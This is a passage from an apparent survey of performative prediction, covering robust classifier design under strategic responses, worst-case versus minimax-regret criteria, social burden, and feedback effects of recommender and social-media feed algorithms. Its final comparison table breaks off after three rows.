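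In a second test on the same records, the designer had observed the data under only three models, which was enough to learn how two of the features responded. The designer assumed that the other seven didn't respond. The plain plug-in model did better when this assumption was true, but the tilted model did better in the worst case when the error could be moderate or large.

Xue and Sun agree with Lin and Zrnic that the plain plug-in model is good enough when the response model is nearly right. But the margin's benefit in their results can't all have come from protection against a wrong response. The classifier with a radius of 0.04 had a lower balanced error (the average of the error rates among defaulters and non-defaulters) than the plain one at every true strength from 0 to 1, including 0.5, where the response model was exactly right. Xue and Sun point out that both classifiers were trained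 to minimise a different loss, which only approximates the error rate.

In the third test, Xue and Sun checked whether the margin could protect a minority. They generated an artificial population in which no single linear rule could suit both the 80 percent majority and the 20 percent minority. The designer knew the response exactly but trained on the mixed population. Increasing the tilt narrowed the gap between the groups but raised the overall risk. Xue and Sun then used 125 people whose group they knew to choose a tilt that would keep the minority's risk at most 25 percent above the majority's, and they came reasonably close.

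In the two credit tests, the true response had the same form as the estimated one and differed only in strength. The tests therefore don't show how well a KL ball protects a designer who has misunderstood what people are trying to do.

### Moving the data instead of reweighting them

A KL ball can change how common the predicted outcomes are, but it cannot add outcomes to which the response model gives zero probability. In the bank example, a designer who expects everyone with a score of 61 to move up to 70 predicts that nobody will have a score of 61. If applicants can add only 5 points, everyone who would repay has exactly that score. The KL divergence is then infinite, and no radius is large enough. For errors about how far people can move, the earth mover's (Wasserstein) distance is a more natural choice, because it treats a score of 61 as only 9 points away from 70.

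In *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) combine retraining with a general type of uncertainty set that includes Wasserstein balls. In each round, the designer builds the set around the data that the last model produced, then picks the model with the lowest worst-case loss over that set. They prove that this process converges to a stable model under suitable conditions, and that in some settings it is equivalent to adding a standard penalty on the squared size of the parameters.

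Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, replace the radius with a price for moving data. For each observed data point ξ, their method finds the point ζ that maximises

ℓ(ζ; θ) − λ(θ)‖ξ − ζ‖².

For each applicant, the designer imagines the move that does the most damage after subtracting a penalty of λ times the squared distance moved. A high λ allows only small moves, so it corresponds to a small ball. λ may depend on the model, so the designer can be more cautious about some models than others. The designer then picks the model that does best on the moved points and repeats the process with the data that model produces.

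This method needs no response model, because the ball surrounds data that the designer has already seen. But its target is a stable model, not an optimal one. Like plain retraining, it converges only if the response is weak enough. Its convergence condition has an extra term because the most damaging points also move whenever the model changes.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on the same public credit records, again with three features that applicants could change. Plain retraining was more accurate than the robust version when applicants didn't respond. When they did, the Wasserstein method and a similar method with a KL ball were both more accurate than plain retraining at every strength of response tested. The robust classifiers lost accuracy on the data from before people responded, and the loss grew with the strength of the response.

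The Wasserstein method's accuracy after deployment rose as the response got stronger. Wang and colleagues suggest that the classifier had moved applicants in a way that made defaulters and non-defaulters easier to separate. This is doubtful because every simulated applicant made the same change, which shifts both groups equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged.

### When the expected response is already the worst one

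Cyffers, Pydi and colleagues point out in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* that a sufficiently flexible classifier can offset a change that is the same for everyone. They therefore study a population in which only the unfavoured class moves, such as loan applicants who would default. They prove that, for this population, planning for the expected response can be equivalent to planning for the worst one.

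In their model, a linear classifier with weights θ gives a person with features u the score θ·u. Deploying it shifts the features of everyone in the unfavoured class by Πθ, where Π is a matrix that describes how strongly each feature responds. The favoured class, a share s of the population, stays where it is. For losses such as the hinge loss, written Φ, the performative risk equals

s E[Φ(θ·u₁)] + (1 − s) E[max over Δ of Φ(−θ·(u₀ + Δ))],

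where u₁ and u₀ are the original features of people in the two classes, and the maximum covers every shift Δ with

√(ΔᵀΠ⁻¹Δ) ≤ √(θᵀΠθ).

This is the risk against an imaginary adversary who can move each unfavoured person within a limited distance. Within that limit, the shift that raises the score most is Πθ, which is also the shift the response model predicts. With a single feature, a weight of 2 and Π = 0.5, the model predicts that people shift by 1, and the adversary can move them by at most 1 in either direction.

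The adversary's limit depends on the classifier's weights, unlike in most worst-case design. Larger weights give the adversary more room, so the optimal classifier has small weights. If every feature responds with the same strength γ, Cyffers and colleagues prove an upper bound on the size of the optimal weights that is proportional to 1/γ. They also prove that the performative risk is convex however strong the response is, so a designer who knows Π can reliably find the optimal classifier.

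This helps explain why a plain penalty on large weights works fairly well even for designers who don't model the response. In Cyffers and colleagues' simulations, repeated full refitting became unstable once the response was noticeable. Gradual retraining did better with a penalty than without one, but not as well as a method that used the response. Estimating Π from successive deployments gave almost the same results as knowing it.

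The proof requires Π to be symmetric and positive definite, which here means that the shift always raises the scores of people the classifier should reject. Under this condition, if the designer knows only a range for the strength of each feature's response, the strongest response is the worst for every classifier, so it is the safe guess. For the coin with a positive μ, the response helps the forecaster, so the safe guess is the weakest response. If qualified people respond too, as in Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's model, no single guess is safe in general.

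## What worst-case design costs

Guarding against the worst response may make a model less accurate, and the people it is used to judge may have to work harder to pass, even when that response never comes. A guarantee that covers every plausible response may also require much more data.

### Accuracy when the worst case does not happen

The coin forecaster who guards against values of μ from 0.1 to 0.3 loses the most from caution if μ is 0.3. The worst-case forecast of 0.5625 then has a risk 0.039 higher than that of the best possible forecast. If the forecaster widens the range to include −0.2, the worst-case forecast becomes 0.5 and this loss rises to 0.056. The best forecast is above 0.5 for some values of μ in the wider range and below 0.5 for others, so the safest forecast is one that doesn't rely on any response.

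Planning for a wide uncertainty set may not change which classifier is chosen. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, studied sets that contain every reweighting of the training data within some distance, such as a KL ball. They prove that the classifier with the lowest worst-case error rate over such a set is the one with the lowest ordinary error rate, unless the set is so wide that the worst-case rate reaches 100 percent. If one classifier is wrong about 10 percent of people and another about 12 percent, an adversary with a KL radius of 0.073 can raise these rates to 23 and 26 percent by giving more weight to the people each classifier gets wrong. The first classifier stays ahead because all mistakes count equally, so for a given radius the worst-case rate depends only on the ordinary error rate.

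Designers usually train classifiers on a smoother loss than the error rate. Hu and colleagues show that, with such a loss, worst-case training amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss, which makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers. On all eight datasets they tested, the robust classifier had a higher ordinary error rate, by 0.1 to 5.6 percentage points. Under the most damaging change in class proportions, it beat the ordinary classifier on only two datasets.

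The same argument applies to the KL ball that Xue and Sun put around an estimated response. If the designer counts errors directly, the ball raises every model's predicted error rate but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the robust method chooses the same model as the plug-in method. The theorem does not apply to Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's sets, which contain only changes that people have a reason to make.

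### Robust training on real shifts

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared 22 methods, in more than 86,000 configurations, on real data about income, house moves, health insurance, traffic accidents and taxi rides. In one setting, the designer trains a model of income on Californians and uses it in Puerto Rico. In another, the designer trains a model of taxi journey times on New York data and uses it in Bogotá. Distributionally robust methods were competitive in three of the seven main settings and did worse in the other four, and their accuracy depended heavily on the configuration.

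Liu and colleagues suggest that these methods perform poorly because they perturb the training data without any information about where the model will be used. Tuning them on a sample from Puerto Rico noticeably improved the results. Knowing why the data differed helped even more. An ordinary model's accuracy fell from 81.7 percent in California to 71.4 percent in Puerto Rico, but adding English proficiency as a feature raised the Puerto Rico figure to 79.7 percent. The same feature made no real difference in South Dakota.

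In these tests, 169 moves lowered accuracy by more than 8 percentage points, and concept shift explained over half of the fall in 87 percent of them. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that shifts in hidden confounders, which are unrecorded factors that affect both the features and the outcome, explain why ordinary training often matches or beats methods designed for shifted data.

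In one simulated example, the outcome rises with a feature within every environment, but environments where the feature is high have low outcomes overall. A model trained on the pooled data learns that the outcome falls as the feature rises. Group DRO, which minimises the loss in the worst group, learns the same wrong relationship. Adding a feature that carries information about the hidden factor that differs between environments improves the predictions.

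None of these shifts was self-induced, since nobody in Puerto Rico was responding to a Californian model. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how well a designer can guard against a population's response. But gaming also produces concept shift, and a designer who guards against the wrong kind of change can expect similarly poor results.

### The burden of a higher cut-off

Defending against gaming also imposes costs on the people a model judges. In the earlier loan example, deserving applicants who start between 600 and 649 have to raise their scores to reach the cut-off of 650. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average cost of passing for qualified people the social burden of a rule f:

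B(f) = E[lowest cost of a change that f accepts | y = 1].

"The Social Cost of Strategic Classification" proves that if a rule is more accurate, once people respond, than the rule that would be best if nobody responded, it also has a higher social burden. The proof assumes that people can worsen their features without effort or money, and that larger improvements take more of them.

Suppose that deserving applicants' scores are spread evenly between 600 and 700 and that each point an applicant has to add is 1 unit of burden. The average burden on deserving applicants is zero at a cut-off of 600, about 3 units at 625 and 12.5 at 650. If applicants can add up to 50 points, the lender wrongly approves a 50-point band of applicants at 600, a 25-point band at 625 and nobody at 650. Raising the cut-off from 625 to 650 therefore adds three times as much burden as raising it from 600 to 625, for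 the same reduction in the band of wrongly approved applicants.

For this reason, Milli and colleagues recommend considering cut-offs between the two extremes. One of their examples is an aid organisation deciding who gets help after a disaster. The people in greatest need may find it very hard to change their data, so a strict rule would hurt them. But a rule that ignored gaming would waste scarce resources on false claims.

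Disadvantaged groups bear more of the burden. If each point gained imposes 2 units of burden on members of one group and 1 on members of the other, the first group's burden is twice as high, and the gap between the groups grows from about 3 units at a cut-off of 625 to 12.5 at 650. The gap also grows with the cut-off if each point is equally burdensome for both groups but qualified members of one group start with lower scores.

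Milli and colleagues found such a difference in 301,536 American credit scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Assuming that every point is equally hard to gain, the researchers calculated that the gap in burden widens as the cut-off rises. It widens faster if Black borrowers find it harder to raise their scores, which the researchers consider plausible because of the wage gap. The scores and repayments are real data, but the researchers assumed how hard it is to raise a score and did not observe anyone responding to a higher cut-off.

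A lender can also make wrong decisions when one group finds it harder than another to raise its scores. According to Milli and colleagues, concurrent work found that the most accurate rule wrongly rejects only members of the disadvantaged group and wrongly accepts only members of the advantaged one. In the loan example, suppose one group can add 50 points and the other only 25. With a cut-off of 640, the lender approves undeserving members of the first group with original scores from 590 to 599 and refuses deserving members of the second with original scores from 600 to 614. The concurrent work also found that subsidising the disadvantaged group's costs can leave everyone worse off.

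Two replies weaken this objection. The burden may be acceptable if people's efforts make them more likely to repay, and Milli and colleagues concede this for rules that help unqualified people improve. People may also respond less precisely than the theory assumes. When Jagadeesan and colleagues modelled applicants who misjudge the rule, the resulting cut-off was lower and the burden therefore lighter. Milli and colleagues suggest raising the cut-off gradually as people learn to game it, and give the example of self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

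Other approaches also impose this burden. Suppose a lender knows only that the limit on how many points applicants can add is between 20 and 80, and applicants are spread evenly across the scores. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the worst-case cut-off is 650, the same as if the lender knew the limit was 50. If a wrongly approved loan counts three times as much as a wrongly refused one, the cut-off rises to 665. So worst-case design adds to the burden when the designer fears gaming more than unfair refusals, as many lenders probably do.

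### Data for a guarantee

A designer may want to guarantee how often predictions will be right after people respond to them. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) calculate how much data such a guarantee requires. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a single prediction. The designer measures the model's errors on a held-out sample, then makes the sets just large enough to cover, say, 90 percent of the sample. If future data come from the same source, future sets will also contain the true outcome about 90 percent of the time. For a model that changes its own data, Mahrous and Di Pietro want this coverage to hold on the data that the stable model produces.

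They measure the strength of the feedback by a number L. If two models are a distance of 1 apart, the probability of any event can differ by at most L between the data they produce. To keep the shortfall in coverage below a fixed size, the designer needs roughly

1/(1 − L)²

times as much data as without feedback. That is 4 times as much at L = 0.5, 11 times at 0.7 and 100 times at 0.9.

If a coin lands heads with probability a + Lθ after a forecast of θ, retraining settles on a forecast of a/(1 − L). With L = 0.7, an error of 0.01 in the estimate of a becomes an error of about 0.033 in the stable forecast. Reducing that error to 0.01 takes about 11 times as many observations.

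The figure of 11 depends on several conditions. It comes from the hardest response of a given strength, and other responses can be much easier. If the event's probability is a − 0.7θ, for example, retraining settles at a/1.7, and the error of 0.01 shrinks to 0.006. The method that comes close to the theoretical minimum needs a smooth, strongly convex loss. Mahrous and Di Pietro's more general method may need 1/(1 − L)³ times as much data, or 37 times at L = 0.7. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The line the researchers fitted to their simulations implies about 200 observations without feedback and 1,290 at L = 0.7, about six times as many.

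If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both the promised coverage and an informative set, meaning one that excludes an outcome. The proof uses two coins. One coin's probability is always slightly above the forecast, up to a limit just below 1, and the other's is always slightly below it, down to a limit just above 0. Retraining therefore drives the forecast almost to 1 for the first coin and almost to 0 for the second. But after any single forecast the coins behave almost identically, and for any fixed number of observations there is a pair too similar to tell apart, so the designer has to allow for both outcomes. This result concerns the hardest responses, and a designer with a good response model may still be able to give useful sets when L is above 1.

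In Mahrous and Di Pietro's lending example, L is the effect of getting a loan on the probability of repayment, multiplied by the highest density of applicants on the score scale. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the effect is 0.2, L is 0.2 and the lender needs 1.6 times as much data. If applicants are four times as dense around some score, L is 0.8 and the lender needs 25 times as much. Mahrous and Di Pietro advise estimating L in a pilot and, if it is 1 or more, reducing the model's influence on decisions instead of collecting more data.

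A designer can also avoid relying on a stable model by making the sets wide enough for the worst response people might make. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert proposed such a method in 2025. Mahrous and Di Pietro think it suits designers who don't know how people will respond, but point out that its sets may be needlessly wide if the response is mild.

### Narrower sets

Defenders of worst-case design can reply that average accuracy hides a model's poor performance for some people. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports results for five tabular benchmarks. XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, averaged 72.9 but scored only 46.0 for the worst group. TabICL, a newer model pretrained for tables, averaged 73.6 and scored 47.5 for the worst group. Better ordinary models may therefore do little to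 close the gap between average and worst-group scores.

Much of the lost accuracy may come from the choice of uncertainty set. Hu and colleagues got better results by letting the adversary change only the proportions of known groups, not the weight of each data point. On the Adult census data, the error rate under the most damaging change in class proportions fell from 30.4 to 19.1 percent, while the ordinary error rate rose from 15.3 to 18.7 percent. But on a set of satellite images, the ordinary error rate rose by 7 percentage points and the worst-case rate did not fall at all. The researchers used the same uncertainty set for training and testing, so these figures assume that the designer has identified the right groups. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) calls the design of practically meaningful sets an open problem.

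Another option is to replace the set with a target. In robust satisficing, the designer chooses an acceptable expected loss τ, then looks for the model with the smallest number k such that, for every distribution Q,

E[ℓ(z; θ)] ≤ τ + k·W₁(Q, P), with z drawn from Q.

P is the distribution of the training data and W₁ is again the earth mover's distance. A small k means the loss rises slowly as the data move away from P. The designer does not have to decide how far the data might move.

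In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) compare robust satisficing with worst-case design over a Wasserstein ball. Their upper bound on the excess loss of worst-case design has a term that shrinks as the ball gets closer to the new data and a penalty that grows with the radius. For robust satisficing, a higher target lowers k but adds a similar penalty. They find worst-case design preferable when the designer knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Satisficing can be better when the designer knows the direction but badly underestimates the size.

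A lender may be sure that applicants will raise their scores but have little idea by how much. Li and colleagues compare the methods for a fixed external shift and test them on stock-ordering problems, so their results may not carry over to applicants whose response changes with the lender's model.

### Minimax regret

Worst-case design can also use a different criterion. Plain minimax looks at the highest risk, so it gives most weight to situations in which every model does badly. Minimax regret looks at the avoidable part of the risk. For the coin, the forecaster solves

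min over θ of max over μ of [R(θ, μ) − R*(μ)],

where R*(μ) is the risk of the best forecast for that μ. This regret compares forecasts on the data each would itself produce, like policy regret, and the forecaster calculates it before announcing anything.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, use a small example to explain the advantage of minimax regret over plain minimax. A forecaster must choose between 0.3 and 0.6 without knowing which of two sources the data will come from. The first source always gives 0.1. The second gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, so even its best forecast, 0.5, has a squared error of 0.25. Plain minimax selects 0.6, because its highest risk is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. Minimax regret selects 0.3. If the data come from the first source, 0.6 has a risk of 0.25 and 0.3 has a risk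 of only 0.04, so a forecaster who follows plain minimax gives up 0.21 there to save 0.03 on a source that is mostly noise.

For the responsive coin, the regret of a forecast θ is

(1 − 2μ)(θ − θ_μ)²,

where θ_μ is the best forecast for μ. If μ is between 0.1 and 0.3, the regret is highest at one end of the range. The forecaster therefore chooses the θ for which the regrets at the two ends are equal:

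0.8(θ − 0.5625)² = 0.4(0.875 − θ)².

The solution is about 0.692. The table compares its regret with that of other forecasts.

| Forecast | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.2 | μ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the feedback (0.5) | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.056 |
| Worst-case (0.5625) | 0 | 0.007 | 0.039 |
| Plug-in, assuming μ = 0.2 (0.667) | 0.009 | 0 | 0.017 |
| Minimax regret (0.692) | 0.013 | 0.000 | 0.013 |

The minimax-regret forecast loses at most about 0.013 against the best possible choice, a third of what the worst-case forecast can lose. Its improvement over the plug-in forecast for the middle of the range is much smaller, since that forecast loses at most 0.017. For a wide range, from −0.2 to 0.3, the minimax-regret forecast is 0.584 and loses at most 0.034, compared with 0.056 for plain minimax.

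The forecast of 0.692 has a weaker guarantee than plain minimax. If μ is 0.1, its risk is 0.260, which is higher than the 0.250 from ignoring the feedback. It does better than ignoring the feedback only if μ is above 0.139. A designer who must never exceed a fixed level of risk, such as a hospital with a safety limit, has reason to prefer plain minimax.

Minimax regret can also choose badly. In another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, model A has a risk of 0.5 in the first situation and 0.9 in the second. Model B looks clearly better, with risks of just over 0.5 and 0.4, but there is also a model C, with risks of 0 and 1. Regret is measured against the best model in each situation, which is C in the first and B in the second. A's highest regret is therefore 0.5 and B's is slightly more, so minimax regret picks A. Plain minimax picks B.

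A wide set can still require more training data after the criterion is changed. Agarwal and Zhang consider sets in which no kind of case becomes more than B times as common as in the training data. The extra regret from having only n training examples is at most proportional to B/√n, so doubling B may require four times as much data for the same guarantee. For squared error and a convex class of models, the bound improves to B/n, and twice as much data is enough.

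## Feedback and preference change in recommender systems

Recommender systems can go wrong even if nobody tries to game them. A recommender may never show people something they would like, and so never collect the clicks that would reveal the mistake. It may narrow what each person watches or buys, or lead everyone to the same few items. It may also change people's tastes and opinions. A designer could use a fitted response model to forecast these problems or guard against their worst forms, but neither approach works for all of them.

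### Training on one's own recommendations

A recommender collects clicks only on the items it shows. If it underestimates how much people like an item, it shows that item less often and collects less data that could correct the estimate, a problem called exposure bias. Suppose a viewer would click on 20 percent of sports videos and 30 percent of celebrity videos, but after a few unlucky trials the recommender estimates the celebrity rate at 10 percent. If it always shows the video with the highest estimated click rate, it will show only sports. Retraining on the resulting clicks never changes this, so the model is stable but not optimal.

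Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users with fixed preferences. They compared recommenders trained once with recommenders retrained every round on choices that earlier recommendations had influenced. Repeated retraining made users behave more alike without making their choices any better for them. Users whose behaviour had become most like other people's tended to benefit least. However, the simulated users already knew, on average, 98 percent of what an item was worth to them, which left recommendations little room to help.

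Chaney and colleagues also warn that exposure bias distorts testing. If a designer evaluates a new recommender on old clicks, the test favours recommenders similar to the one that produced those clicks. A response model fitted to the same clicks can have the same bias.

The usual remedy is to estimate what people would have chosen if the recommender had not influenced what they saw. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) gives a toy example in which a film recommender wrongly infers that two users have the same preferences, and argues that causal estimates avoid this error. One such method gives more weight to clicks on films that are rarely shown, so each click on a film shown to one in ten users counts ten times. This method cannot correct for films that the recommender never shows, because they have no clicks to weight.

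The best field evidence on exposure bias is the sleep-reminder campaign described earlier, which Luo and colleagues studied on a Chinese platform with over 400 million daily users. They analysed 200,000 people, half of them from the group whose feeds the platform had altered. The change was tiny, at most one boosted video per person on a platform that recommends about 400 videos a day to a typical user. Only 18 percent of the group received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the control group. If the campaign affected only people who received a reminder, it raised their late-night use by about 93 percent that week. Across the whole group, late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher eight weeks later. The increase in total use was about 1 percent for six weeks and then disappeared.

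Luo and colleagues considered whether the celebrities had simply advertised celebrity content. After the campaign, the recommender gave more space to categories that celebrity fans already watched. People also watched a larger share of what it recommended, but this share rose no more in celebrity-related categories than in others. Advertising should have had the most effect in the celebrity-related categories, so Luo and colleagues think the recommender had learned to match videos to people better. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, did not change.

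Some details fit this explanation less well. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of games in people's feeds was 3.9 percent higher than in the control group, while the share of celebrity entertainment was only 0.6 percent higher. Luo and colleagues also expected the recommender to learn most about users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. Their estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups of users are not statistically significant.

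The platform probably could not have forecast the result from its logs, because on this account the cause was missing data. The researchers found it through a randomised trial, but only because they kept measuring after the campaign ended.

Worst-case design can make exposure bias worse. Suppose a designer knows only that the click rate for celebrity videos is between 5 and 35 percent, while sports videos reliably get 20 percent. A worst-case designer assumes 5 percent and shows sports, so the recommender never collects the data that would narrow the range. The designer should experiment instead. Giving one recommendation in a hundred to celebrity videos would lose at most 1.5 clicks per thousand recommendations, and if their true rate is 30 percent, the estimate after a hundred such trials will almost certainly be above 20 percent.

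### When exposure changes what people like

Exposure bias can occur even when people's tastes are fixed. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens if seeing an item changes how much a person likes it. The paper uses "filter bubble" for a recommender's narrow selection and "echo chamber" for the effect of repeated exposure on a person's interest. (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner used "echo chamber" to mean a stable model.) The loop is degenerate when the distance ‖μ_t − μ₀‖₂ grows without limit, where μ_t is the list of a user's interests after t rounds and μ₀ is the original list.

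In the simplest version, each showing changes the user's interest in an item to

μ_{t+1} = (1 + k)μ_t + b.

With b = 0 and k = 0.01, a hundred showings multiply the user's interest by 2.7. With k = −0.01, the user gets bored, and a hundred showings reduce interest to 37 percent of its original level. Whether interest keeps growing therefore depends on k, which is a property of the user, while the recommender affects how often the item appears and so how fast interest changes.

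Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who sees five items per round. For about half the items, a click raises the user's interest by a small step and a showing without a click lowers it by the same amount. For the rest, the effect is reversed. A user with an interest of 1 in an item clicks on it 73 percent of the time, so if clicks raise interest in that item, showing it makes the next click more likely on average. Four of the five recommenders they tested soon settled on the five items whose appeal grew fastest. A recommender that knew the user's interests exactly narrowed them faster than algorithms that had to learn them, and a random recommender narrowed them most slowly.

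Exploration is therefore a less reliable remedy here than for exposure bias. It usually slows the narrowing, but it can also help the recommender find the items that hold people most strongly. Jiang and colleagues suggest limiting how often each item appears, which requires the pool of items to grow at least in proportion to the number of rounds. A news site already meets this requirement, but a shop with a fixed range cannot.

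These results show what would follow if clicks reinforced interest, but they are not evidence that clicks do. A designer could estimate k by varying how often people see an item and measuring their interest later. Without that estimate, a designer planning for the worst case would have to assume that k is positive and limit repetition for everyone, including people who enjoy listening to the same album every day.

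### Individual variety and shared hits

A recommender can give each person more variety while making the whole population's choices more concentrated. Suppose four shoppers each buy a different product. A recommender then leads them all to split their purchases between coffee and vitamins. Each shopper now buys two products instead of one, but the shop sells only two products instead of four.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found a similar pattern when they simulated two years of shopping, starting from the records of 2,191 Amazon customers. They regularly retrained each recommender on the simulated purchases and varied the adoption rate, the probability that a customer picks from the recommended list. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over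 products and close to 1 when a few products account for nearly all of them. Raising the adoption rate from 0 to 100 percent lowered the average coefficient for individual customers by 11 to 35 percent, depending on the recommender, but for most recommenders it raised the coefficient for all customers' purchases combined.

Similarity between customers depended even more on the recommender. The overlap between customers' purchases rose by up to 110 percent with LightGCN, which ended up recommending only the 20 most popular items, and fell by up to 33 percent with NeuMF. NeuMF was also the most accurate recommender in the test, and at full adoption it left the concentration of sales roughly unchanged, so avoiding concentration does not necessarily reduce accuracy.

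The individual figures are harder to interpret. Each customer's coefficient covers only the products that customer has bought, so it measures how evenly people spread their purchases, not how many different products they buy. Someone who buys only coffee gets a coefficient of 0, as does someone who buys fifty products once each.

The following year, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) added listening records from the music site Last.fm and tracked the changes month by month in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*. After two simulated years, people who followed more recommendations still mostly had more even consumption. But at any given rate of following recommendations, individual consumption became less even over time. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain in variety is an illusion created by looking only at the final month.

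That decline may have little to do with recommendations. It appeared at every adoption rate tested, including zero, where customers ignore the recommender. When simulated customers choose for themselves, 40 percent of their options are generally popular items and another 40 percent are their own past favourites. These rules could produce narrowing without any recommender.

The evidence on collective concentration is clearer, because concentration rose with the adoption rate. In the Amazon simulation, one recommender raised the collective Gini coefficient from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. Concentration grew more slowly over time and approached a limit. On Last.fm, where listeners' tastes overlapped much less, the same recommenders had milder effects.

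Field studies have found different effects of recommendations on individual variety. According to Barlacchi and colleagues, Lee and Hosanagar found in controlled experiments at an online retailer that recommendations based on similar customers' purchases increased individual variety and reduced collective variety. Studies of the music service Spotify found that recommendations made individual listening less varied. The two newspaper experiments described earlier also had opposite results. A designer therefore can't safely reuse a response model from another site, or even from another recommender on the same site.

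Concentration is easier to forecast than individual narrowing. Before deploying a recommender, a designer can compare the lists it would produce and see whether everyone's list contains the same 20 items. If so, a cap on how often any item appears would limit the damage without requiring an accurate model of how people respond.

### Feeds and opinions on Facebook and Instagram

Many people worry that feeds polarise users by showing them mostly views they already hold. During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta researchers tested this on consenting users. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first measured how common such feeds were. The median American Facebook user got 50.4 percent of their content from friends, pages and groups who shared their politics, and 14.7 percent from those on the other side. About a fifth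 of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. But only about 7 percent of what the median user saw was about politics.

The researchers then moved content from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of some of the 23,377 participants. Over three months, this cut its share of what they saw to 36.2 percent, compared with 53.7 percent in the control group. These participants compensated slightly by reacting more often to the like-minded posts they still saw. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

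*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a companion experiment in which a chronological feed replaced the ranking algorithm for three months. People spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and Facebook users saw less uncivil content. Their polarisation, political knowledge and other main attitudes did not change significantly.

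The experiments measured what happened when researchers weakened or removed an algorithmic feed that participants had already been using. The lack of effect may mean that ranking has little influence on political views, which is the simplest explanation. But removing the feed would also have had no effect if it had influenced people earlier and that influence lasted.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

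Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching users from an algorithmic to a chronological feed and the reverse. X users could choose between the two in the summer of 2023, when the researchers paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, regardless of which they had used before.

Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president. Among people who had used the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on political views. Neither switch changed people's party loyalty or their hostility towards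 the other party.

Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm promoted posts by conservative activists, and some of its new users began to follow such accounts. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so the change lasts after the algorithm is switched off. In a small sample of feeds, people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithm would have seen 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts on their chronological feed than people who had used the chronological feed throughout.

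Brown and colleagues included this kind of memory in their transition map. A designer who fitted a memoryless response model to data on people leaving the algorithm would have wrongly predicted almost no effect on people joining it.

Another possible explanation is that people who had used the chronological feed before the experiment differ from other users in ways that affect how they respond. Only 24 percent of participants had used it, and they had chosen it over the default. Gauthier and colleagues found the same asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they could not adjust for personality.

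Engagement looks easier to predict than opinion. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a fitted model to estimate the effects of a chronological feed. The model predicts 1.5 fewer retweets per user on average, which agrees with the small, statistically insignificant fall in engagement that Gauthier and colleagues found. But in about a third of the months studied, the model predicts an increase, so a designer who ran a one-month trial could get the direction of the effect wrong.

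### Changing what the algorithm promotes

Experiments that target particular kinds of posts have changed people's feelings about the other party. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic views either down or up in the X feeds of 1,256 people. After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The effects are similar in size and opposite in direction, as one would expect if the response were regular over this range, but both estimates are uncertain and the true effects could be close to zero.

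*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. For up to six months around the 2024 US election, five alternative algorithms promoted material such as reliable news or posts likely to appeal to both parties. Together they reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The table compares the five experiments.

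| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Use or engagement | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off (Facebook, Instagram) | 3 months | Much less time | No significant change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less like-minded content (Facebook) | 3 months | Less engagement with like-minded content | Effects of 0.12 s.d. or more ruled out |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on (X) | 7 weeks | Up 0.14 s.d. | 0.12 s.d. more conservative |
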